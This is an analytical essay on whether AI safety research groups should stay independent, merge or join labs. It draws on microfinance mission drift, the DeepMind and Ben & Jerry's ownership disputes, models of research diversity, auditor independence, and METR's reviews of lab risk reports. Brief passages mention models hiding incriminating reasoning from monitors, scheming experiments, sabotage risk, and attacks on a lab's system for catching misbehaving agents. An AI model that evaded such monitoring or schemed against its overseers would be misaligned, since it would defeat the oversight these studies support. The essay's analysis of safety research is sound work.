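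*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) looked for mission drift in 11 years of data, which covered 379 institutions in 74 countries according to MicroCapital. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city customers. Several other studies from the same period also found no convincing evidence of drift. Mission drift is therefore not inevitable, even for organizations that have to cover their costs by lending.

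The regressions in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* are less reassuring, since they link both higher average profits and higher average costs to larger loans. The link with costs makes sense because a $100 loan takes almost as much paperwork as a $1,000 loan, so an inefficient lender has a strong reason to prefer the larger one.

Lenders that convert from nonprofits to for-profit companies seem to drift from their original mission. In data on 1,558 institutions over 15 years, lenders that converted made larger loans than those that stayed nonprofit, and a smaller share of their borrowers were women. The same differences appeared when the converted lenders were compared with themselves before conversion. This rules out the possibility that they had always been different, but some may have converted because they already planned to serve richer customers.

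The two results are compatible. If 5% of lenders converted and their average loan grew by 40%, the average across all lenders would rise by 2%, which an industry-wide study could easily miss. Joining a lab is more like converting than like ordinary growth, because the organization gets a new owner with its own reasons for wanting the work. The result for converted lenders is therefore more relevant to a safety team, though it is less reassuring.

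Average loan size can also be a misleading measure of mission drift. Suppose a lender with 100 loans of $200 adds 50 loans of $1,000 and uses the profit to make 20 more $200 loans. Its average loan rises from $200 to about $435, although it serves 20% more poor customers. Similarly, a safety team might spend a larger share of its time on the lab's products and still do more long-term research than before, because the lab has paid for it to grow. Anyone checking for drift should therefore track how much of the original work continues, as well as the share of the team's time it takes.

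A lender's governance may matter too. In a student thesis covering more than 600 institutions in 90 countries, Rosales found that lenders with a board committee on social performance made smaller loans and reached more women. The committee may not have caused the difference, since lenders that care about poor customers are presumably more likely to set one up. A committee's influence also depends on what the owner allows.

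### DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose AI, and promised it an ethics board. DeepMind was not a charity, but its founders wanted the resources of a rich parent company without being fully under its control, and many safety researchers would want the same.

For several years after Google bought DeepMind, its founders were largely free to pursue the research they wanted. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, could stay in London and work on more or less whatever he liked. With Google's money, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Neither had an obvious use in Google's advertising business, so DeepMind is evidence against the view that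 absorption always ruins ambitious research.

DeepMind's ethics board did less to reassure outsiders. The company wouldn't say who sat on it, so they couldn't find out whether the board had ever stopped anything. A promise to set up such a board relies on the company's good faith, since the public can't complain that a secret board has failed to act.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on the same reporting, lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among the options. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. The managers were asking for these rights seven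 years after the sale, when Google already owned everything they wanted to take with them and could refuse.

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, has said that Hassabis moved researchers onto shared code and towards defined goals after the merger, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). The digest summarizes an interview briefly, so its details deserve some caution. If it is right, the merged group gave up some of its researchers' freedom in exchange for a successful product, Google's Gemini models.

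Whether this counts as drift depends on which of DeepMind's purposes one considers. Gemini is arguably DeepMind's most direct attempt to build general-purpose AI, but if DeepMind also meant to stay partly outside Google's control while doing so, it failed. Google's ownership may not explain the turn to products. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competition from ChatGPT with less money, and might have rushed out a product even sooner.

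### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker well known for its political activism. The sale is a useful comparison for research groups because few companies have tried so hard to protect a mission in a contract. Page and Katz (2012) argue that company law did not force the directors to accept the offer, contrary to what some people believed, and that the directors could have tested their existing takeover defences.

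The terms of Unilever's merger with Ben & Jerry's are public because Ben Cohen, a co-founder, filed the agreement in court with *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022). Independent directors held seven of the board's eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever promised to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand, and could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, chose the chief executive and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

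Under the agreement, the company would also try to make its agreed measures of social performance grow faster than its sales. A significant part of top managers' bonuses would depend on social performance, and the board would be mainly responsible for awarding that part.

It also set a minimum for charitable giving, part of which the board could direct to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation:

annual giving = $1.1 million × (producer prices ÷ 1999 prices) × (sales volume ÷ 1999 volume)

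The last ratio could never fall below one. If prices doubled and volume tripled, the company would owe $6.6 million a year, so neither inflation nor growth would make the commitment trivial. But the guarantee lasted only ten years, after which the company could stop giving if the foundation's activities and performance were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Throughout, the foundation could receive money only if none of its trustees disparaged the company.

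Enforcement was the weakest part of the agreement. Two named people, acting together, could enforce the clauses on staff benefits, job cuts, the company's presence in Vermont, a living wage and a small venture fund. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. Nobody outside the deal had an express right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, which left only Ben & Jerry's itself, now owned by Unilever, to enforce them. These rights were much narrower than Food Online (2000) suggested when it reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement.

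The gap mattered little while the two sides got on. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Unilever responded by selling the trademark rights in Israel to a local company. The board sued in July 2022, citing its responsibility for the brand (Ben & Jerry's, 2022). The agreement allowed the board to block trademark deals by the chief executive but did not mention deals by Unilever. The two sides settled later that year.

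In a second lawsuit, the directors accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and President Trump and of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's.

Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight remaining board members had gone by late January 2026, leaving only two directors, both linked to Magnum and Unilever. A new nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, had ended the terms of three, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The merger agreement restricted removals, but a term limit can achieve much the same result by changing who is eligible to serve. Magnum called its changes "wholly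 aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The directors' side had answered earlier allegations in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026), and pointed to the clause that leaves removal to the independent directors. If Magnum is right about her conduct, it had a decent reason to want a new chair. But an owner in a dispute with an independent board can often find a decent reason, which is why the agreement didn't leave the decision to the owner.

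In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors and the foundation had argued in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026) that they could enforce the clause on the board's powers. The judge ruled that they had no right to sue on the company's behalf, but admitted that the limits on their power to sue were "in tension with" the authority the agreement gave the board (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The ruling therefore didn't settle whether Unilever had censored anyone.

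Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that directors can still challenge the new rules on who may sit on the board. The two claims that survived in full concern money Unilever allegedly owed under the 2022 settlement. Ben & Jerry's was to receive $2.5 million, and another $2 million was meant to help Palestinian almond growers. Unilever and Magnum had agreed to let these two claims proceed for now, so their survival doesn't prove they are strong. Still, a court can much more easily decide whether an owner paid a fixed sum than whether it respected a social mission.

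### Which protections could anyone enforce?

Two famous cases can't show how often such protections fail. An owner and a board that get along produce no court filings, and a small team may drift from its mission without leaving any record. DeepMind attracts biographers partly because it was successful. These biases run in different directions, so nobody can correct for them by assuming that protections fail more or less often than the known cases suggest. The cases are more useful for showing how particular protections work under pressure.

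| Protection | Who could enforce it | Was it tested? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate board | DeepMind: nobody outside Google, as far as is known. Ben & Jerry's: directors, on some points | DeepMind: not in public. Ben & Jerry's: yes | DeepMind's managers failed to win more autonomy. Most of the Ben & Jerry's board left, and part of the dispute remains in court |
| Contract protecting the mission | Mainly Ben & Jerry's itself, which the new owner controlled | Yes, in two lawsuits | The first ended in a settlement, and a judge dismissed most of the second |
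| Ring-fenced budget | The foundation, for a single payment in 2000 but not for annual giving | Yes, in 2026 | The foundation says Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum says it remains committed to doing so |
| Right to publish | Ben & Jerry's directors had powers over marketing but no clear right to sue over them | Yes | The judge did not decide whether censorship had occurred |
| Right to leave as a group | Nobody without the owner's consent | Yes, in DeepMind's talks | Google refused |

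DeepMind merged with Google Brain about nine years after Google bought it, and the Ben & Jerry's board had its serious conflict with Unilever 21 years after Unilever bought the company. Either period would be long enough for a safety team that expects the next three years to matter most, but both ended when independence began to conflict with the owner's interests. Google was competing with OpenAI, and Unilever was caught in a political dispute. A safety team could reach that point much sooner, perhaps the first time it recommends delaying a release.

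A safety team therefore needs someone outside the lab who can enforce its terms. Companies sometimes accept this arrangement. Unilever, for example, agreed to pay the reasonable legal fees of two people who could enforce the clauses on jobs and wages. A safety group could ask for a charity outside the lab's control to have the same right to enforce terms on its research agenda and freedom to publish. The terms should be specific enough for a judge to apply, such as a fixed number of researchers, a minimum share of computing power and a deadline for reviewing papers. They should also stop the lab from changing who is eligible to oversee them.

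A safety team's funding is safer if the lab pays it in advance. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's dispute with Magnum shows the weakness of annual payments that need the payer's approval. In July 2026 the foundation said that its operations were at risk, Harvey (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. A charity that already held a year's money for a safety team would not have to wait for the lab to approve a payment or for a court to order one.

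This reserve would also make it practical for the team to use a right to leave. If ten researchers cost $300,000 each a year, $3 million would let them leave together and work for a year while they looked for new funders. The lab would have to agree in advance that they could take any research that was safe to share. It may well refuse, but the team will have the most bargaining power before it signs.

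## Models and experiments on the value of separate research groups

Merging a safety team or moving it into a lab can hurt the field, even if the team keeps its mission, when the team gives up a method that nobody else was trying. Suppose five groups each try a different approach to a safety problem, and each approach has a 10% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all rest on the same assumption, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance is 10%.

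Both cases have five organizations, so counting organizations doesn't measure diversity. Five nonprofits might all try to catch misbehaving models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. If models began to leave out the incriminating parts, all five would fail at once. One organization whose five teams used unrelated methods could have the full 41%. Most real groups are somewhere in between, because even groups with different methods often share a funder, test the same few models and hire people who trained in the same places.

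Philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much variety a research community needs and what produces it. Much of their evidence comes from equations and simulations, which can show that an effect is possible but not how large it is in any real field.

### Dividing researchers between methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so each chemist, deciding alone, picks it. If crystallography doesn't work, the whole community fails, even though each chemist made a reasonable choice.

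Kitcher gives each method a ceiling p, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff. With n people, the chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−gn))

where a larger g means that the method gets close to its ceiling with fewer people. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the stronger method is

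n = (gN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2g

With 20 chemists, ceilings of 50% for crystallography and 30% for guesswork, and g = 0.2 (all invented values), the formula assigns about 11 chemists to crystallography and nine to guesswork. This gives the community about a 70% chance of success, compared with 49% if all 20 use crystallography. The last nine people would raise crystallography's chance by less than five percentage points, but they give guesswork a 25% chance. If g were 0.02, however, both methods would be so short of people that all 20 should work on the stronger one.

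Continental drift is one of Kitcher's historical examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and it later turned out that continents do move.

Kitcher suggests that selfishness can help produce this kind of variety. Suppose whoever finds the molecule's structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, because more people are competing for the same prize. With the numbers above, the chemists stop switching when 14 use crystallography and six use guesswork. The community then has a 68% chance of finding the structure, which is nearly as high as its chance under the best possible split.

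Salaried researchers, whether at a lab or a nonprofit, don't earn less when ten colleagues join the same project, so they lack the prize-seeker's reason to leave a crowded method. A funder or research director has to give them a reason, for instance by paying for work on neglected methods.

Kitcher also considers methods in which the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up as others join. Suppose each method needs eight people to reach its ceiling, and all 20 chemists are using crystallography. A chemist who switches alone has a 1.3% chance of the prize, compared with 2.5% for staying, so nobody switches. If five switch together, each has a 4.1% chance, and the community's chance of success rises from 50% to about 71%. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can switch methods and bring a whole group along.

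A merger can therefore add variety if it combines several tiny groups around a neglected method that none of them could make work alone. Absorption into a lab can reduce variety. In the same example, guesswork has a 25% chance of success with six people but only 9% with three, so a lab that hires half of such a team removes well over half of the team's value to the field.

Kitcher's model does not depend on who employs the researchers. A single director could divide them among methods in the best possible way and do slightly better than the prize-seekers, but would have to know each method's prospects and want what is best for the field. Kitcher concedes that exact probabilities are an idealization. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized the model and proposed one in which research approaches are points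 on a landscape that scientists can learn about only by exploring it. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) extended that approach and found that a mix of research styles helps only when the problems are hard enough. Most AI safety problems presumably are, but routine testing of a model before release may not be.

### Can researchers share too much?

Researchers in separate organizations usually share less information than colleagues do. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in papers from 2007 and 2010 that this can be an advantage. In one version of his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug seems better. After each round, they update their opinions using their own results and those of the doctors they are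 in touch with.

In Zollman's model, a doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing more about the new one. If the new drug is better but has an unlucky run, and every doctor hears about it, they may all give up on it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two others, some will miss the bad news and keep prescribing the new drug. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

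In the 2010 paper, Zollman found that strong initial opinions can protect a group in the same way, since stubborn doctors don't abandon a drug after one bad run. But when doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within the time allowed. Research communities need transient diversity, which means disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

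In AI safety, for example, a well-known group might try a method for detecting deception and get a poor result because of a bug, and everyone else might then drop the method. Separate groups offer some protection against this, but only if some of them doubt the result.

The benefit of poor communication depends heavily on the simulations' settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of values. Zollman had given the new drug a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. The advantage also shrank when there were more doctors or when each treated more patients, because more data is less likely to mislead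 everyone.

AI safety arguably falls in the small range where the effect exists. The field has few researchers, its experiments are often small, and it is hard to tell which of two methods is better. But slow communication is harmful when time is short. With 100 doctors and Zollman's success rates, a fully connected group took 20 rounds on average to agree and was right 99.12% of the time. A group connected in a ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds. If each round took a week, that would be five months compared with 38 years. The gap is smaller in smaller groups, but the ring was slower at every size tested.

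Rosenstock and colleagues point out better ways to avoid settling on the wrong theory. Researchers can share everything as long as some of them keep testing the option that looks worse, or the community demands more data before it gives up on any option. They also cite a simulation in which some members only want to spread their own view. More connected groups did better in that simulation, presumably because honest results reached more people. This is relevant to AI safety because companies publish research about their own products.

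*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* similarly treats sparse networks as one of many ways to keep a group's approaches varied for a while. Others include people's reluctance to change what they are doing and errors in passing on ideas. A group can therefore benefit from variety without isolating itself.

The usual historical example is also weaker than it looked. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show them well. Zollman and others blamed this widely read study for ending research into the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature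 of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. They doubt that another case of harm from too much communication will be easy to find.

### Diverse teams and able teams

A lab that can hire almost anyone may still not assemble the best possible team. A well-known argument for this comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Each of their simulated problem solvers has a few rules for improving a solution and gets stuck when none of the rules helps. A team gets stuck only when all its members are stuck at the same point. The best individuals in a large pool tend to have similar rules, so they get stuck in the same places, and a team picked at random can beat them. The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M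 researcher says* reports that this held for groups of 10, 20 and 40.

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. One reason to doubt them is that their theorem depends mostly on the assumption that someone in the pool can improve any imperfect solution. A large enough random team will then contain every kind of solver and never get stuck, while a team of copies of the best solver can get stuck. The assumption also leaves out the possibility that many people can't make progress on a problem at all, which is a real worry in a field that needs advanced mathematics or experience with large models.

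*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyses the models that Hong and Page used, and concludes that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. The paper does suggest that diversity sometimes wins. A modest lesson for safety groups is that if a lab and a nonprofit choose staff with the same tests, their researchers may have the same blind spots, but this doesn't mean that either should hire people who fail the tests.

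### Evidence from programming contests

Researchers can use contests to study what happens when more people work on the same problem. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The organizers divided the programmers into virtual rooms, almost always of 15 to 20 people, and gave the rooms in each round the same problems. Room size depended partly on how many people failed to turn up. Those people dropped out before seeing the problems or their rivals, so comparing rooms comes fairly close to a proper experiment.

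Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The most likely explanation is that people try less hard when they have less chance of winning. But someone who needs one good solution cares about the best score, and the effect on the best score depended on the problem. For problems of a single familiar type, each extra competitor lowered it by about 5.5 points. For problems that combined several types, where nobody could be sure which approach would work, each extra competitor raised it by about 2.2 points.

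The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the gain on uncertain problems may not be. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives that gain a margin of error of nearly four points either way. Even if the estimate is exactly right, going from 15 competitors to 20 would add about 11 points to a best score that averaged 314, an improvement of 3.5% for a third more people. That may be worthwhile when contestants work for prizes, but it looks less so when a funder has to pay all of them a salary.

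*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory and shows that the most expert contestants may try harder when more people enter, because they expect to face a stronger runner-up. There is little sign of this on TopCoder, where extra competitors lowered high scores more than low ones. However, Boudreau and colleagues warn that the scoring system could have produced that pattern, since scores can't fall below zero.

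Safety groups compete for grants and credit but rarely for a single prize, so crowding may discourage them less than it discouraged the programmers in the contests. The contests may also overstate the benefit of having more groups. Programmers working alone for 75 minutes can hardly copy one another, whereas research groups read the same papers for years. Boudreau and colleagues say extra competitors make an exceptional result more likely if they bring independent approaches.

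### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams were more likely to introduce ideas that displaced earlier work. They used a disruption score, which works as follows for a paper:

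disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper and none of its references, and a score close to −1 means that nearly all of them cite both.

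Team sizes differ between fields, which could have produced the result, but Wu and colleagues found that most of the effect remained when they followed the same people between small and large teams. This makes it harder to argue that the effect arises only because original people prefer small teams, although people may still choose small teams for their strangest ideas and large ones for everything else.

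In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the paper's authors, advises funding "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". The data support "smaller" better than "disconnected", because the analysis measures how many people worked on each paper, not how much the teams talked to each other.

Findings about team size don't support small organizations. According to The Conversation, the effect shows up between one and ten people. A lab with thousands of employees can publish a paper by three of them, and a nonprofit with 15 staff can put everyone on one project. If this research is any guide, a merger makes research less disruptive only when the merged organization also puts more people on each project. Large teams' work also attracted attention quickly, while small teams' work often took much longer to be recognized. This delay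 matters if advanced AI arrives within a few years, because a disruptive idea may be recognized too late to be useful.

### What labs were publishing in 2024

A group that wants to add variety needs to know what the labs already cover. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper one topic, even if it fitted several.

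| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misbehaving models | 1 |
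| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that may be hostile | 0 |

Two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. A standard measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the topics' shares. Here it is about 4.2, so the papers were roughly as concentrated as if the labs had divided them equally among four topics. The three labs together published on nine of the eleven topics, but five of those had no more than three papers each.

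Commercial incentives explain some of this. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its owner, so a lab would do some of it even if it didn't care about safety. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to gain little extra incentive to study deliberately built examples, interacting systems or safety by design, and thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside funding. But their count leaves out unpublished work, which may differ a lot from what labs publish. For example, labs have a reason not to publish defences that attackers could study.

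The figures are now out of date, and work on at least two of the neglected topics has since advanced. One is the control of hostile models, which researchers outside the companies were already exploring when the labs had no papers on it. By October 2026 OpenAI had the internal system for catching misbehaving agents that METR and Redwood employees attacked. The other is the study of misbehaving models, on which the labs had published one paper by mid-2024. The scheming experiment on this topic began at Redwood and continued at Anthropic with fuller access. These examples don't update the percentages, but they suggest that labs take up ideas that outside groups have developed.

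In the first section's formula for comparing options, r is the share of a move's value that the lab would have got from another hire anyway. For someone who joins a lab to improve training on human feedback, r is probably high. For a specialist in how AI systems interact, it may be much lower, because few other people would do the work. But if the lab has no commercial reason to want that work, the share that survives the move, s, may be low too. Specialists in neglected subjects therefore have a good reason to ask for firm promises before moving, and a decent reason to stay outside if the lab won't give them.

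### What it costs to stay separate

None of the models includes the cost of setting up an organization, but every independent group has to raise money, keep accounts and find someone to run it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups of six researchers each need three people for this work, or 30 in total. If one organization with 60 researchers could manage with 12, merging would free 18 salaries, enough for three more teams of six. A merger could therefore pay for new approaches if the merged organization chose to spend the savings on them.

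Good research leaders are harder to find than accountants, and Resolution has described a shortage of experienced people for founding teams. Ten organizations need ten people who can set a research direction, and each of those people will also spend time on donors, hiring and leases. In a larger organization, the same ten could leave most of that work to other staff. If the field has only six such people, four of the ten groups will have weak leadership, and each of those four may have a 3% chance of success rather than 10%.

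Slow exchange between groups, which Resolution's founders gave as a reason to merge, hinders research even when it protects variety. The harm is greatest for research that builds on other people's results, and much smaller for a team pursuing a long proof that no one else can help with.

The opening example allows a rough comparison of these costs with the benefit of variety. Suppose that merging the five groups saves enough money and time to raise each approach's chance of success from 10% to 12%. If all five approaches survive, and they still succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success rises from 41% to 47%. If one approach is lost, the chance is 40%, so losing one approach in five is enough to cancel a 20% relative gain for each of the others. If two are lost, it is 32%. People planning a merger usually estimate the savings with some care, but they should give at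 least as much thought to which projects will end.

### When a merger reduces diversity

Merging two groups that use the same method on the same problem only slightly reduces the variety of research in the field. The field may lose a useful check, because one group could have caught the other's mistakes, but a merged organization can ask two of its teams to repeat an important experiment separately. The loss is much greater when the groups disagree about which method will work and the merged organization makes them choose one. Leaders are likely to want this choice soon after a merger, since duplication is easy to cut and two rival research programmes can look like duplication to anyone outside them.

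A merger can also make approaches more likely to fail together, even if it ends none of them. In the example, suppose the merged organization keeps all five approaches, and each has a 12% chance of success unless a shared problem, such as a funder's withdrawal, makes them all fail. If that problem has a 20% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 0.8 × 47%, or about 38%, which is below the original 41%. Separate groups that depend on the same funder already run much of this risk, so they have less to lose by merging.

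A federated structure such as Resolution's, in which research directors control their own areas, could avoid some of these losses. The simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that teams should share their data and failures quickly, because hiding them mostly slows everyone down, but that no single person should be able to end a line of work after one bad result. Each director could have a budget fixed for two years and the right to hire people whom the chief scientist wouldn't have picked. The organization should be willing to close areas when the two years are up, or it would keep paying for methods that everyone else has good reason to abandon.

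Outsiders can't easily tell whether an announced federation works. The best evidence would be a team that kept its funding while pursuing something the chief scientist expected to fail. Until such a case exists, a small group considering a merger could get a written answer about who can close its research area, and on what grounds, before it gives up its own board.

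## What outside groups can see and how freely they can report

A research group that stays outside the labs is free to contradict them in public, but its objections won't count for much unless it has seen the relevant evidence and can publish what it found. Factory and pollution inspectors faced this problem long before AI evaluators, and researchers have studied what makes inspectors' reports honest.

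### Who pays the inspector

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on a random half of 473 plants. Auditors were randomly assigned to those plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

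Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did, and a suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely record a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so dishonest individuals alone don't explain the old system's failure.

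The plants' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined measure, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They presumably did so because the regulator received the audits and could punish the plants. Without a regulator, equally honest published reports might not have reduced pollution.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors who expect someone to repeat their measurements have a good reason to be honest whoever pays them, though central payment gets most of the attention.

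*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied almost 17,000 inspections of factories that supply multinational brands. Inspectors recorded fewer violations when they had inspected the same factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection. The inspectors weren't randomly assigned, and a factory may have fixed some of its faults by the second visit, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. It still suggests a problem with rotating AI evaluators. Rotation would stop them getting too friendly with a lab, but few people know how to assess a frontier model, and less experienced replacements might find fewer problems.

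### Reviewing what a lab has written

METR doesn't charge the labs, so it avoids the most obvious fault of the old system in Gujarat. But it still depends on them for access, and the terms of that access have changed a lot since 2025.

That summer METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. OpenAI also reviewed METR's public report. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had taken out, including details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that the removals didn't affect the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI had given assurances,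 but not exactly what they covered.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, which lets a reviewer judge whether the public version leaves out anything that would change a reader's mind. METR admitted at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again received an unredacted version and found the evidence generally clear.

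METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

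METR's review of Anthropic's report is useful because it separated whether the lab was right from whether the lab had shown that it was right, two questions that press coverage tends to merge. METR also published its original review next to an updated one, so anyone can see what changed after Anthropic planned revisions to its report. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. A reviewer who works from the lab's own account can find errors in the argument but may never learn of evidence the lab left out.

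### The exercise with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms and is unusually frank about their weaknesses. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, as it had under some earlier agreements. It sent them a draft a week ahead as notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied.

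Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. This makes it easier to persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Suppose ten companies take part in exercises like this one and the two with the worst results withdraw. The public would see eight fairly reassuring cases and have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

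The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed from the report without any note.

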